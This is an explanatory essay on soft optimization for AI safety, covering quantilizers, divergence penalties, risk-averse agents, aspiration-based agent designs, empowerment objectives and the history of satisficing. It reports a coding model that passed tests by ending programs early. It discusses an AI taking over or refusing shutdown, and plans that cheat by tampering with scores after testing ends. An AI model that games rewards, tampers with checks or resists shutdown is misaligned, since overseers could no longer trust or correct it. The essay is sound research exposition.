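| Method | Gibberish scores 100 | Gibberish scores 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
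| Best-of-10 | 1% | 1% |
| Penalty, β = 50 | 0.7% | almost 100% |
| Penalty, β = 20 | 10% | almost 100% |

The penalty fails because it limits an average. If one output's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and the others barely change, the divergence is only about 0.006, even though that output is now 1,000 times as likely.

*Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal by Kolb that reports no results, treats the usual penalty as a baseline to improve on. It proposes training a model to sample from the reference model's outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the model a quantilizer. In the simplest version, the developer caps the reward smoothly at the threshold and trains as usual. When success depends partly on luck, a model that imitates successful histories may learn to gamble. For example, many people who became millionaires within a week had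 bought a lottery ticket. Kolb notes that the standard training algorithm already corrects for this, but that quantilization would need a further correction.

### Evidence on over-optimization

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far optimization helps before it does harm. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Increasing the smaller models' size or training data reduced the problem. The divergence penalty did not measurably improve the large model's ratings at a given distance from the reference model, although the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

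Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso explained in 2024 when the penalty should fail. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, weakening the penalty can keep making the model more useful. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which suggests that the case in the right-hand column of the table is not typical of current ones. They warned that future sources of reward might be different.

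In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan recommended a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. It is the average ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1, rather than the average logarithm of that ratio. For the output that became 1,000 times as likely, it is about 1 instead of 0.006, so the same change incurs a far larger penalty. They also compared the situations that policies lead to, not just the actions they take. Their method reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards in four settings, including language-model training. It brings the penalty closer to a quantilizer's limit, but it still needs a reference policy that behaves reasonably well.

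Some developers have instead dropped the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason through mathematics problems, does so because such a model has to move far from its starting point. It replaces the learned reward with an automatic check of the answer. Such checks can also have flaws. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that a coding model in training had learned to end a program early so that it passed tests that never ran. Staying close to a reference model makes such tricks less likely only if that model rarely uses them.

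### Risk-averse AIs

Another proposal keeps the maximizer but makes its utility function concave, so that each additional unit of a resource adds less utility than the one before. Such an agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Some alignment researchers hope that a risk-averse AI with the wrong goals would accept a modest, reliable reward for cooperating instead of gambling on seizing control.

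Suppose an AI could try to take over, with an even chance of gaining a billion units of resources and an even chance of ending up with nothing. The payment that would persuade it not to try depends on how concave its utility function is:

| Utility of x units | Smallest sure payment it prefers to the gamble |
|---|---|
| x | more than 500 million |
| √x | more than 250 million |
| 1 − e^(−x/10) | about 7 |

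With the square-root function, the agent is risk-averse but would still require far too many units to give up the takeover. The last function works because it levels off at 1, so a billion units are worth hardly more than 100. Even if the takeover had a 99 per cent chance of success, the agent would accept about 46 units instead.

This approach needs no base distribution, and people could use the AI for tasks that no person can do. But the agent must believe it will get the payment. If it expects to get nothing when people replace it, even a small chance of a successful takeover is better. Risk aversion can also favour drastic action. If the agent had to choose between a 90 per cent chance of receiving 46 units for cooperating and a takeover with a 99 per cent chance of success, it would choose the takeover. Like the agent that never stops counting its paperclips, it can always gain by making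 its reward more certain, which it might do by taking control from people.

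## Agents that aim at a target: aspiration-based designs

Quantilizers, penalties and risk-averse agents all limit how hard a machine maximizes something. Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wants to give machines a target or range for some measured quantity instead of something to maximize. Such an aspiration-based agent can fail by overshooting as well as by falling short. Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project with about 15 part-time volunteers. In the project's example, people would ask a climate-management system to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP, instead of giving it a function of temperature and GDP to maximize.

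### The case against objective functions

The project's members suspect that nobody will ever find an objective function that is safe to maximize. People have never agreed on what is valuable. Even if they did, someone would still have to turn the agreement into a formula that a computer can evaluate, and then check that the machine follows it. A powerful maximizer may exploit any mistake in this process, so the project's first rule is that a powerful AI must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world.

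The rule still allows some optimization. For example, an agent may make its own choices as random as its task permits, because that randomness is a property of its policy (its rule for choosing actions), not of the world. The project also counts an agent as a maximizer only if it runs an optimization procedure on some function and acts on the result. Without this condition, every agent would count as a maximizer, since an observer can always find a function that the agent's past choices maximize.

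A target can also be wrong. The climate goal doesn't cover rainfall, so a plan that dries out a continent could meet it. But many plans usually meet a target, as with a satisficer's threshold, so designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them. Much of the case for these agents depends on how good those criteria are.

A satisficer that needs at least ten apples is free to collect as many as it can, but an agent that must average exactly ten is not. If the second agent turned itself into an apple maximizer, as Armstrong feared satisficers would, it would miss its target. It could still build a separate machine that maximizes something else, a problem the project has left for later.

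### Learning to reach an average

In 2023 Clément Dumas, an intern of Heitzig's, spent two months trying to train such agents by reinforcement learning. He started from Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much total reward to expect after each action. An ordinary Q-learner then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Dumas's first agents aimed at every step for a point between the lowest and highest estimates, fixed by a setting from 0 to 1. At 0 they minimized and at 1 they maximized. At 0.5, with two actions worth 2 and 10, an agent would toss a coin between them to average 6. This worked on slot machines, where a choice affects only the reward, and the average total rose in proportion to the setting. In most tasks a choice also affects what the agent can do next. The relationship is then hard to predict, so a designer couldn't tell in advance how close to maximizing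 such an agent would come. In one small example the average total was 20 times the square of the setting, so 0.5 gave 5 instead of a proportional 10.

He then gave the agent a target for the whole task and subtracted each reward from it. Suppose the target is 10 and the first step pays 15 or 1 with equal chances. After the 1, the agent aims for another 9 and gets it. After the 15, it would need to lose 5, which is impossible, so it ends with 15. Its average total is 12.5. To average 10, it would have to settle for a total of 5 when the first step pays 1.

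The third version could do this, because it adjusted the later targets to what was still possible. But it needed accurate estimates of what each action was worth, whereas a maximizer only needs to rank the actions correctly. If two actions are worth 8 and 16 but the agent estimates them at 4 and 8, a maximizer still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 8 picks the same action and gets 16, twice its target.

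When trained on the slot machines, the agents at first underestimated later rewards. They took the largest rewards early, overshot the target, and then learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each round. Simple subtraction gave more stable results than adjustment, although only adjustment is correct in theory.

Near the end of the internship, Dumas trained two reference agents separately to supply the estimates. After a million training steps, adjustment did as well as subtraction on the slot machines and in a simple boat race. It did poorly in an empty grid where the agent had to walk to an exit. Dumas suspected that one reference agent had mostly learned about staying in a corner and the other about reaching the exit, which made their estimates incompatible. He called the results promising for slot machines but inadequate for more complex tasks.

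### Planning towards a target

Heitzig thought these difficulties came more from the learning methods than from the idea of aiming at a target. He switched to planning, where the agent starts with a model of the world that predicts the consequences of each action.

In the project's example, a household robot can get apples from a market that sells them in packs of three. It can walk there, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one pack or two. Suppose its target is an average of 2.5 apples.

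| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Target if it takes this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm works like this:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, compute the lowest and highest expected total for every state and every action.
2. Give each action the present target if that lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
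3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the present one, and one whose target is at or above it.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average the present target.
5. Carry out the action, see which state results, and set a new target at the same relative position in that state's range. Then return to step 2.

If the robot's two options in step 3 are staying at home and walking, it walks with a probability of 5/6 and buys one pack, which averages 2.5 apples. If one of the two is the bus, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus already has the right target. A target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market in time, its range there is 3 to 6 apples, so its new target is 3.75, again a quarter of the way up. It buys one pack with a probability of 3/4 and two packs otherwise. Since it arrives in time only two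 thirds of the time, it again averages 2.5 apples.

The last step also covers cases where the robot doesn't know what it will find. Say another bus is equally likely to go to a small market or a large one. The robot can expect to bring home between 2 and 6 apples from the small market and between 6 and 14 from the large one, so the average range for this bus is 4 to 10. A target of 7 is halfway through that range, so the robot's new target is halfway through the range at whichever market it reaches. That is 4 apples at the small market and 10 at the large one, which average 7. If the robot kept aiming for 7 at either market, it would get only 6 apples at the small one and average 6.5.

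In symbols, let an action have the range L to H and the target E. The relative position is

λ = (E − L) / (H − L)

and a next state with the range l to h gets the target

l + λ(h − l)

L is the average, over all possible next states, of l plus what the agent gains on the way, and H is the same average with h in place of l. Going the fraction λ of the way from l to h in every state therefore brings the average the same fraction of the way from L to H, which is exactly E. The proof works backwards from the last step of the task and shows that the expected total equals the target if the first target is within the possible range, the model is correct, and the task has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one.

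This holds only if the model is right. If the first bus reaches the market a third of the time instead of two thirds, the robot brings home 1.25 apples on average, half its target.

The project later replaced the single number with a range, such as 19 to 23 apples. Hitting an exact average can require an oddly precise plan, and a range leaves more plans to choose from. If the upper end of the range is the highest total possible, the agent only has to reach at least the lower end, as a satisficer does.

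### Several quantities at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the algorithm to cover them. Their example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, at no more than €1 each. If o, a and c stand for the oranges, the apples and the cost in euros, the goal is any combination with

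c ≤ o + a = 10

The person who sets the goal decides in advance which combinations of fruit and money are acceptable, much as Simon's job seeker could set separate levels for pay and travel. The agent never adds fruit and money into one score. The set of acceptable combinations must be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two of them is also acceptable.

The possible results form a range when there is one quantity and an area when there are two. The area may have very many corners, and computing its exact shape takes too long in a large task. Dima and colleagues instead use a simpler shape inside it, a triangle for two quantities and a four-cornered pyramid for three. Each corner of the simpler shape is the expected result of one complete reference plan.

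For example, take three plans for getting apples. Staying at home brings none and costs nothing, going to the market brings 12 for €6, and ordering a delivery brings 12 for €12. A shopper who wants an average of 6 apples for €4 can stay at home half the time, go to the market a third of the time and order a delivery a sixth of the time. No single plan gives that average, but a mixture can because the target lies inside the triangle formed by the three plans' results.

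The agent can depart from the reference plans. At each step it may pick any action, such as a safe one, plus a balancing action in the direction of each corner. It then gives the first action as much probability as the target allows, and moves and shrinks the set of acceptable results to fit the action it takes.

The calculation before a task begins grows in proportion to the number of transitions between states. After that, the time for each step doesn't depend on the number of states. This takes much less computation than comparing complete plans, but a realistic world has far too many states to list their transitions.

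The method also has to find suitable reference plans, and Dima and colleagues could not prove how long that takes. In simulations on randomly generated trees of choices with two actions at each step, the number of attempts rose roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. These simulations were the paper's only full experiments, and they tested the speed of the preparation but not the safety of the agent's behaviour.

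### Choosing a safe plan

Simple safety criteria can fail badly. In another of the project's examples, an agent can pick or eat up to six apples a day and has seven days to end up with 14. The designers tried two criteria to discourage extreme behaviour. One kept the target close to the middle of the range still achievable after the day's action, and the other kept the daily change in the number of apples small.

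| Criterion | Apples picked each day |
|---|---|
| Target near the middle of the remaining range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Small change today | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Both added together | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more in the last three days |

All three rules lead to a day with the maximum of six apples, although two a day would have been enough. They fail because they look only one step ahead.

Dima and colleagues therefore suggest further-reaching criteria. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down. In a world without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could cause. A robot that can cause eight has a potential of 3 bits, and one with access to a control room where it can cause 1,024 has 10 bits. Preferring states with a lower potential should keep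 the robot out of the control room, even if nobody thought to forbid it. But the measure doesn't distinguish good possibilities from bad ones, so it would also discourage the robot from going near a fire alarm.

A second criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, which it might learn by watching people do similar tasks. The measure is the same divergence that developers use to keep language models close to a reference model, and it has the same weakness on tasks that nobody knows how to do. Other criteria include the variance of the total and the distance between the first and last states of the world.

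The project's members don't want the agent to minimize any of these measures, because an incomplete list of dangers would be another faulty objective. They suggest choosing at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(−β × loss)

where the loss combines the criteria. With β at 2, an action with a loss of 0.2 is about 3.3 times as likely as one with a loss of 0.8. The agent would then still take the riskier of these two actions 23 per cent of the time. Raising β makes that rarer but brings the agent closer to minimizing the loss, so the designers have to choose between two risks.

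The criteria, like a harmless default, take the agent outside the scope of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about power, because its choice no longer depends on expected utility alone. They can also penalize plans that give the agent power. The theorem doesn't establish whether they would do so reliably in a complicated world.

### Problems with the guarantee

To compute the range in step 1, the agent has to find the plans that give the highest and lowest possible totals, so it solves a maximizer's problem before it starts. Heitzig and his colleagues would answer that computing a plan is different from carrying it out, and that two more moderate reference plans can replace the extreme ones. The second point is stronger, since a planner that never searches for extreme plans has none to use. But moderate plans narrow the range of targets the agent can guarantee. With the extreme plans, the agent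 may give an action a target at the very end of that action's range, and it then behaves like a maximizer or minimizer for the rest of the task.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers only the average. When the range is 4 to 10, the easiest way to average 7 is to toss a coin, then maximize after heads and minimize after tails. The project's members point out that a machine given the task of restoring the climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, since the average temperature would be right. Similarly, a one-in-a-million chance of 24 million apples averages 24 apples.

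Averages are good enough for small, repeated tasks. The project imagines a household that eats 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve. If x apples are left, it sends the robot out for

21 + (5 − x)

which is the cement manager's feedback rule with full correction. One week's surplus lowers the next week's target, so errors don't build up. Nobody can correct an ice age the following week.

Designers can restrict the extremes directly, for example by asking for 26 apples on average with a standard deviation of at most 3. In the version of Dima and colleagues, they can also set limits on the probabilities of particular events, such as at least a 95 per cent chance of making the tea and at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking a cup. Unlike a quantilizer's bound on expected harm, these limits protect only against events that somebody listed, but they don't require a trusted base distribution.

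Endless checking is less of a problem for these agents than for Bostrom's paperclip counter. An agent that assigns equal chances to having nine or eleven paperclips meets a target of ten on average, so it gains nothing from a recount. If the designers add a limit on the variance, the agent has a reason to check again, but only until the variance is within that limit.

One critic argued that the danger comes from conflicting goals, not from maximization. A machine with a target of a few trillion paperclips could still come into conflict with people who would try to stop it, and the surest way to reach its target might be to get rid of them. The project's members replied that a system should refuse such a task, and that a human jury might have to approve each plan made by the most powerful systems. They describe non-maximizing as possibly necessary for safety but not sufficient. The reply is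 reasonable, but safety then depends on the refusal and the jury, which the algorithm doesn't supply.

There is also little evidence from tests. The project says it tries its agents in gridworlds, small grids of squares used to study safety problems. The third post in its online series, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, announced a post on test environments, but the series went on to the complexity of the calculations and to models of the damage from misaligned optimization. The project holds that engineers should write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world. Today's leading AI systems are mostly large trained networks, and nobody has written down how they decide. Decision transformers are closer to current practice because they are networks that learn to produce actions leading to a requested total, but as a learned method they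 lack the planner's guarantee.

### From targets to human power

Heitzig's next proposal went back to an objective function. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. The AI makes no guess about what a person actually wants. For each possible goal g, it estimates the probability V(g) that the person could achieve it, and measures the person's power as

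W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and one who can choose among eight has 3 bits. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, has four possible goals and can reach each with a probability of one half. The squared probabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives 0 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, reliable control counts for more than a larger number of gambles.

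The AI also prefers to spread power evenly. If one person can choose among eight outcomes and another between two, they have 4 bits together, as do two people who can each choose among four. With the simplest settings, the AI compares the sums 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 and 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and prefers the lower one, which is the even split. It also has a reason to make commitments, because in its model, people prepare for the worst thing it has not ruled out. Labelling its buttons correctly or promising to obey certain commands gives people more to rely on.

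This is hard to reconcile with SatisfIA's first rule, since people's power is a function of the state of the world. Heitzig and Potham's AI maximizes it only "softly", meaning that it usually picks better actions but not always the best. If the long-term scores of two actions are −1 and −2, it picks the first 80 per cent of the time when the parameter that controls softness is 2, and 99.9 per cent when it is 10. Designers can therefore make a soft maximizer as close to a full one as they like. A better defence of the objective is that it leaves people able to pursue many different goals, so a mistake about what they want does less damage. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it might be safer than maximizing utility directly, which is a weaker claim than saying that nothing should be maximized.

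*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) examines an objective of the same kind and lists several drawbacks. The AI might manipulate what people believe, shift power from some people to others, or gain power relative to humans. It might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, since the objective counts against switching off a useful machine when this reduces what people can achieve. An agent that only has to buy 24 apples has no such general reason to keep running once the task is over.

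### Several setpoints and language models

Targets can also take the form of setpoints, as in a living body. Theories of homeostasis describe an animal that acts to reduce its "drive", the gap between its present internal state and a stable one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) states the problem as minimizing the expected distance from the setpoint, where the state may consist of several quantities at once. With one quantity and squared distances, what the agent minimizes is

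(average − setpoint)² + variance

The second term rules out the coin toss between an ice age and runaway warming. With a setpoint of 21 apples, a certain 20 gives a loss of 1, while an even chance of 11 or 31 gives a loss of 100, although its average is 21. But the agent is now a maximizer again, of the negative distance. It gains nothing from apples beyond the setpoint, but it can always gain a little by reducing the variance further, so Bostrom's argument about endless checking applies to it.

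In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models can keep quantities near setpoints. They ran the models in long text-based simulations with one or more quantities to regulate. The models seemed to understand the task and often handled it well at first. They succeeded to the end in some runs, but in others they suddenly began to increase a quantity without limit, or focused on one goal and neglected the rest. They seldom recovered once this had started.

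The results give some support to SatisfIA's view that a decision rule should not be left to emerge from training, since models that followed the instruction at first later behaved as if more were always better. They don't show why the models changed. The models may have been repeating a pattern in their own earlier actions, which would look like maximizing even if they had no objective to maximize. The simulations were also very simple, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

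## What alignment research took from Simon and what it changed

Alignment researchers took the word "satisficing" from Simon but dropped most of his theory, including the search for alternatives and the aspiration level that changes with experience.

### The citation trail

Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* doesn't mention Simon. Its satisficer is the threshold agent, which is content with any plan that reaches its threshold. When a commenter objected, Armstrong quoted Wikipedia's definition of satisficing as a strategy that tries to meet an acceptability threshold. The commenter thought that contentment had to be part of the utility function, since a capable agent would ignore any restriction outside it, and compared Armstrong's satisficer to a man who cares only about money and obeys the law but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. Armstrong replied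 that an agent with contentment in its utility function is already a maximizer, and the two agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology. Neither discussed search, the subject of Simon's rule.

By March 2015 the meaning of "satisficer" had drifted further. Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, proposed one that other agents would have to accept, even if they cared mainly about another goal v and only slightly about the satisficer's goal u. Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, commented that the result would come close to the maximum of u while barely changing the expected v. This describes a low-impact agent with no aspiration level.

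One commenter in the discussion *defining a proper satisficer* came closer to Simon, describing a satisficer as an optimization algorithm with a different stopping condition. It might stop after a fixed number of steps, when it has made no progress for a while, or, if searching takes a lot of resources, at the first solution that meets the constraints, which is Simon's rule.

Taylor's quantilizer paper followed later that year. MIRI announced it as a form of satisficing but didn't mention Simon either, and defined satisficing much as Armstrong had, by a minimum expected utility. A quantilizer has no such minimum. With q set to 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of its base distribution even if every plan in that tenth is poor.

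Heitzig's SatisfIA project uses Simon's other term, "aspiration", for any goal stated as a constraint. One of its examples is that a spaceship should on average reach a certain point in a week, with a standard deviation of at most 100 kilometres. The project's glossary mentions aspiration levels that adjust to results, but sets them aside because they are a means of maximizing reward. Simon had suggested that such levels might lead people to make the same choices as a maximizer in the long run, so the project has some reason to avoid them.

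Shinriki and colleagues cite Simon's 1955 and 1956 papers and allow the aspiration level to change. But they study how animals and machines learn to choose, and they are concerned with lost reward rather than safety.

### Ten plans, one of which cheats

To compare the designs, suppose an AI can choose among ten plans. Nine are honest, and a proxy objective correctly scores them from 1 to 9. The tenth is worthless but gets 100 by tampering with the scoring. The table shows how often each rule picks the tenth plan, first when all ten are equally common in the base distribution, and then when the tenth has a base probability of 0.001 and the other nine share the rest equally.

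| Rule | Equally common plans | Rare cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficer, level 6, inspects plans in random order | 20% | 20% |
| Satisficer, level 6, draws plans from the base distribution | 20% | 0.22% |
| Satisficer, level 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Agent with a target of exactly 7 on average | 0–6% | 0–6% |

At level 6, five plans are satisfactory and the satisficer takes the first one it finds, so the risk depends on the order of its search. It never picks a rare cheat if it inspects the most common plans first, but always does if it starts with the highest-scoring ones. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is no safer, since an AI that inspects three plans at random and picks the best one will cheat 30 per cent of the time.

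A satisficer that draws plans from the base distribution is in effect a quantilizer whose q is the share of the distribution that reaches its aspiration level, here 44.5 per cent. Because the designer fixes the level at 6, the matching q depends on how many plans reach it. The designer of a quantilizer instead fixes q itself, here at 0.5, so the cheat's probability can at most double whatever the scores are.

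*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The comparison fits when the cheat is rare, but with ten equally common plans, one in five of the acceptable plans is a cheat. Heitzig similarly objected that unsafe ways to reach a goal may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them, which is why SatisfIA adds safety criteria.

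The agent with a target can choose the plan worth 7, or toss a coin between 6 and 8. But it can also cheat with probability p and otherwise take the plan worth 1, as long as

100p + (1 − p) = 7

which makes p about 6 per cent. It can't cheat more often than that, because the cheat's score is so high that it would overshoot. A less extreme cheat is more dangerous here. If tampering produced a score of only 10, the agent could cheat two times in three and still average 7. A limit of 3 on the standard deviation would cut the 6 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but the two in three only to one in two.

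None of these rules can distinguish a high score that comes from cheating from one that reflects a real breakthrough. If the tenth plan were really worth 100, the maximizer would be right to choose it, and a satisficer with level 6 that searched in random order would miss it four times in five. Artinger and colleagues report that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A designer who gives up the maximizer accepts such losses because she doesn't trust the score.

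### Two reasons to stop

Simon wrote in his 1953 draft that models of rational choice differ mainly in what they take as given. He listed the relationships that determine each alternative's pay-off among the usual givens. He then limited what the chooser knows and can compute, but still let the chooser decide what counts as satisfactory. Alignment researchers doubt that the pay-offs are specified correctly. MIRI's example is a system that has to make money on the stock market, with an objective that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. The system could compute that objective perfectly and the omission would remain.

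| | Simon's chooser | Armstrong's threshold agent | Quantilizer | Aspiration-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why not maximize? | limited knowledge, time and computing power | the objective may be wrong | the objective may be wrong | the objective may be wrong |
| Who sets the standard? | the chooser | the designer | the designer, as a fraction | the user, as a target or range |
| Does it move? | up after easy searches, down after failures | no | no | only to keep the average on target |
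| What picks among acceptable options? | the order of search | nothing specified | chance, weighted by the base distribution | safety criteria and chance |

The two motives call for different levels. Suppose the AI knows what the ten scores are, and each inspection shows it one of the plans at random, at some cost. With a plan worth 6 in hand, another inspection gains it

(1 + 2 + 3 + 94) / 10 = 10 points

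on average. The cost of searching therefore justifies stopping at 6 only if an inspection costs at least 10 points, which is more than any honest plan is worth. If it costs less than 9.1 points, the AI should keep looking until it finds the cheat.

A faster computer can inspect each option in less time, so on Simon's reasoning it should have a higher aspiration level. The safety argument doesn't support raising the level, because a score of 100 is just as suspect on a fast machine as on a slow one. If anything, a faster machine is more likely to find the cheat, which gives the designer more reason to keep the level low.

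The designer also has to set the level without knowing what honest plans can achieve. In the example, they can reach 9 but not 10, and she sees only a proxy that goes up to 100. A house seller who asks too much learns that his price is too high because he gets no acceptable offers. If the designer asks too much, the AI still delivers a score of 100, so she doesn't learn that her level was too high.

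### Levels that rise with success

If the AI's level rose after easy searches, as Simon expected people's to, each rise would remove an honest plan from the acceptable ones and leave the cheat:

| Level | Chance of cheating, random order | Chance of cheating, rare cheat drawn from the base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0.22% |
| 7 | 25% | 0.30% |
| 8 | 33% | 0.45% |
| 9 | 50% | 0.89% |
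| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If the level starts at 6 and goes up by one after each success, the AI is certain to cheat on the fifth task. With the rare cheat, the chance that it cheats on any of the first four is less than 2 per cent, so a designer who tested the AI on those would probably see nothing wrong. *Embedded Agency* warns of a similar problem with adversarial forms of Goodhart's law, in which someone or something exploits the measure on purpose. Outside adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over, and those that arise from the system's own optimization don't appear until that optimization is powerful enough.

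The aspiration level could instead move part of the way towards each result, as in Cyert and March's formula for firms. Honest results can then never raise it above 9. But even if the level moves only 4 per cent of the way, a single cheat that scores 100 raises it from 6 to 9.76, and from then on only the cheat is satisfactory.

In Simon's model, the difficulty of searching keeps a person's aspiration level from rising too far. Searching is seldom difficult for a machine that can check thousands of plans a second, so its aspiration level could rise much further. Letting the level rise with success would therefore undo most of the safety benefit of satisficing, unless a person had to approve each increase.

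Letting the level fall is more promising. Suppose the AI has a level of 10 and at first considers only the nine honest plans. Its search fails, and it can either lower its level to 9 or look for more plans. Looking for more plans leads it to the cheat. A designer could have the AI lower its level first, though it would then get poorer results on hard tasks. This works only if the cheat is not among the plans the AI considers from the start, because otherwise the search succeeds and the level never falls.

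Shinriki and colleagues' work suggests another reason to let the level fall. They show that their learning rule in effect values each option at

(1 − share of plays) × satisfaction level + share of plays × average pay-off

Suppose the aspiration level is 0.6. An option that has paid off 20 per cent of the time and accounts for half of all plays then has a value of 0.4. If the agent stops choosing it until it accounts for a tenth of plays, its value rises to 0.56, although the agent has learned nothing new about it. Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting". An agent whose level is out of reach therefore keeps returning to options it had given up. This is harmless with slot machines, but not when an option is dangerous.

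### Simon's name in work on language models

Simon's name has reappeared in recent work on language models, though not always with his rule. Chehade and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, cite his 1956 paper for the idea that people optimize their main objectives and make sure that the others reach acceptable levels. Their method, SITAlign, applies this while a language model writes its answer, without retraining the model. The user chooses one quality to maximize, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum for each of the others, such as harmlessness. For every token (a word or part of a word), the method works like this:

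1. Take the ten likeliest next tokens.
2. For each one, let a baseline model complete the answer, and estimate how the result would score on each quality.
3. Give each quality that has a minimum a weight, which is zero if the answer would exceed the minimum anyway.
4. Raise the probability of tokens with high weighted scores, and draw one.

Computing the exact weights would take too long at every token, so the method approximates them.

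To find a suitable minimum, Chehade and colleagues had a small language model answer questions from a safety dataset and scored the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers concluded that reaching such a threshold is enough, although GPT-4 judged up to a tenth of the answers that reached it to be harmful.

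They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the qualities. On the safety dataset, SITAlign did better on helpfulness by 22.3 per cent, measured by how often GPT-4 rated an answer at least as good as the baseline model's. The other method did better on harmlessness. SITAlign's gain therefore comes partly from giving up harmlessness above the minimum. GPT-4 also helped set the threshold and judged the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

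SITAlign's minimums resemble the separate aspiration levels of Simon's 1955 model, but Simon's chooser has a level for every quality and maximizes none. Similarly, the organism in his 1956 paper has no main need. SITAlign, by contrast, maximizes helpfulness, with a penalty for moving away from the baseline model. If the ten scores in the example measured helpfulness, and the cheat was harmless enough to meet the minimum, the method would push the model towards the cheat. The minimums also apply only on average, so an even mixture of answers that score −8 and −16 meets a minimum of −12. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether their approach reduces the over-optimization of rewards, the problem that led alignment researchers to satisficing.

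Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, returns to Simon's own reason for satisficing. He argues that an agent built on a language model can't work out the best policy over all possible futures, so it has to find a course of action that seems adequate given its information and resources. He would judge its decisions by what it knew and could do at the time, which is close to Simon's procedural rationality. The agent also has to decide how much time, money and human attention to spend on deciding, so it faces the same regress that troubled the economists.

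Foster worries about agents that use up resources before anyone notices. For example, an agent that monitors a cloud service may respond to an anomaly by renting more machines and exceed its budget. He wants agents to plan within budgets for money, time, computing and risk, and to simplify their approach or accept lower quality as a budget runs out. This is Simon's falling aspiration level, except that a spending limit lowers it instead of a failed search.

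A budget doesn't protect against a wrong objective, since tampering with a score may use fewer resources than doing the work. Foster's distinction between capability and authority is more useful here. An agent may be able to delete a database without having permission to do so for its task. A limit on authority can rule out tampering no matter how high it would score, but only if someone thought to forbid it.
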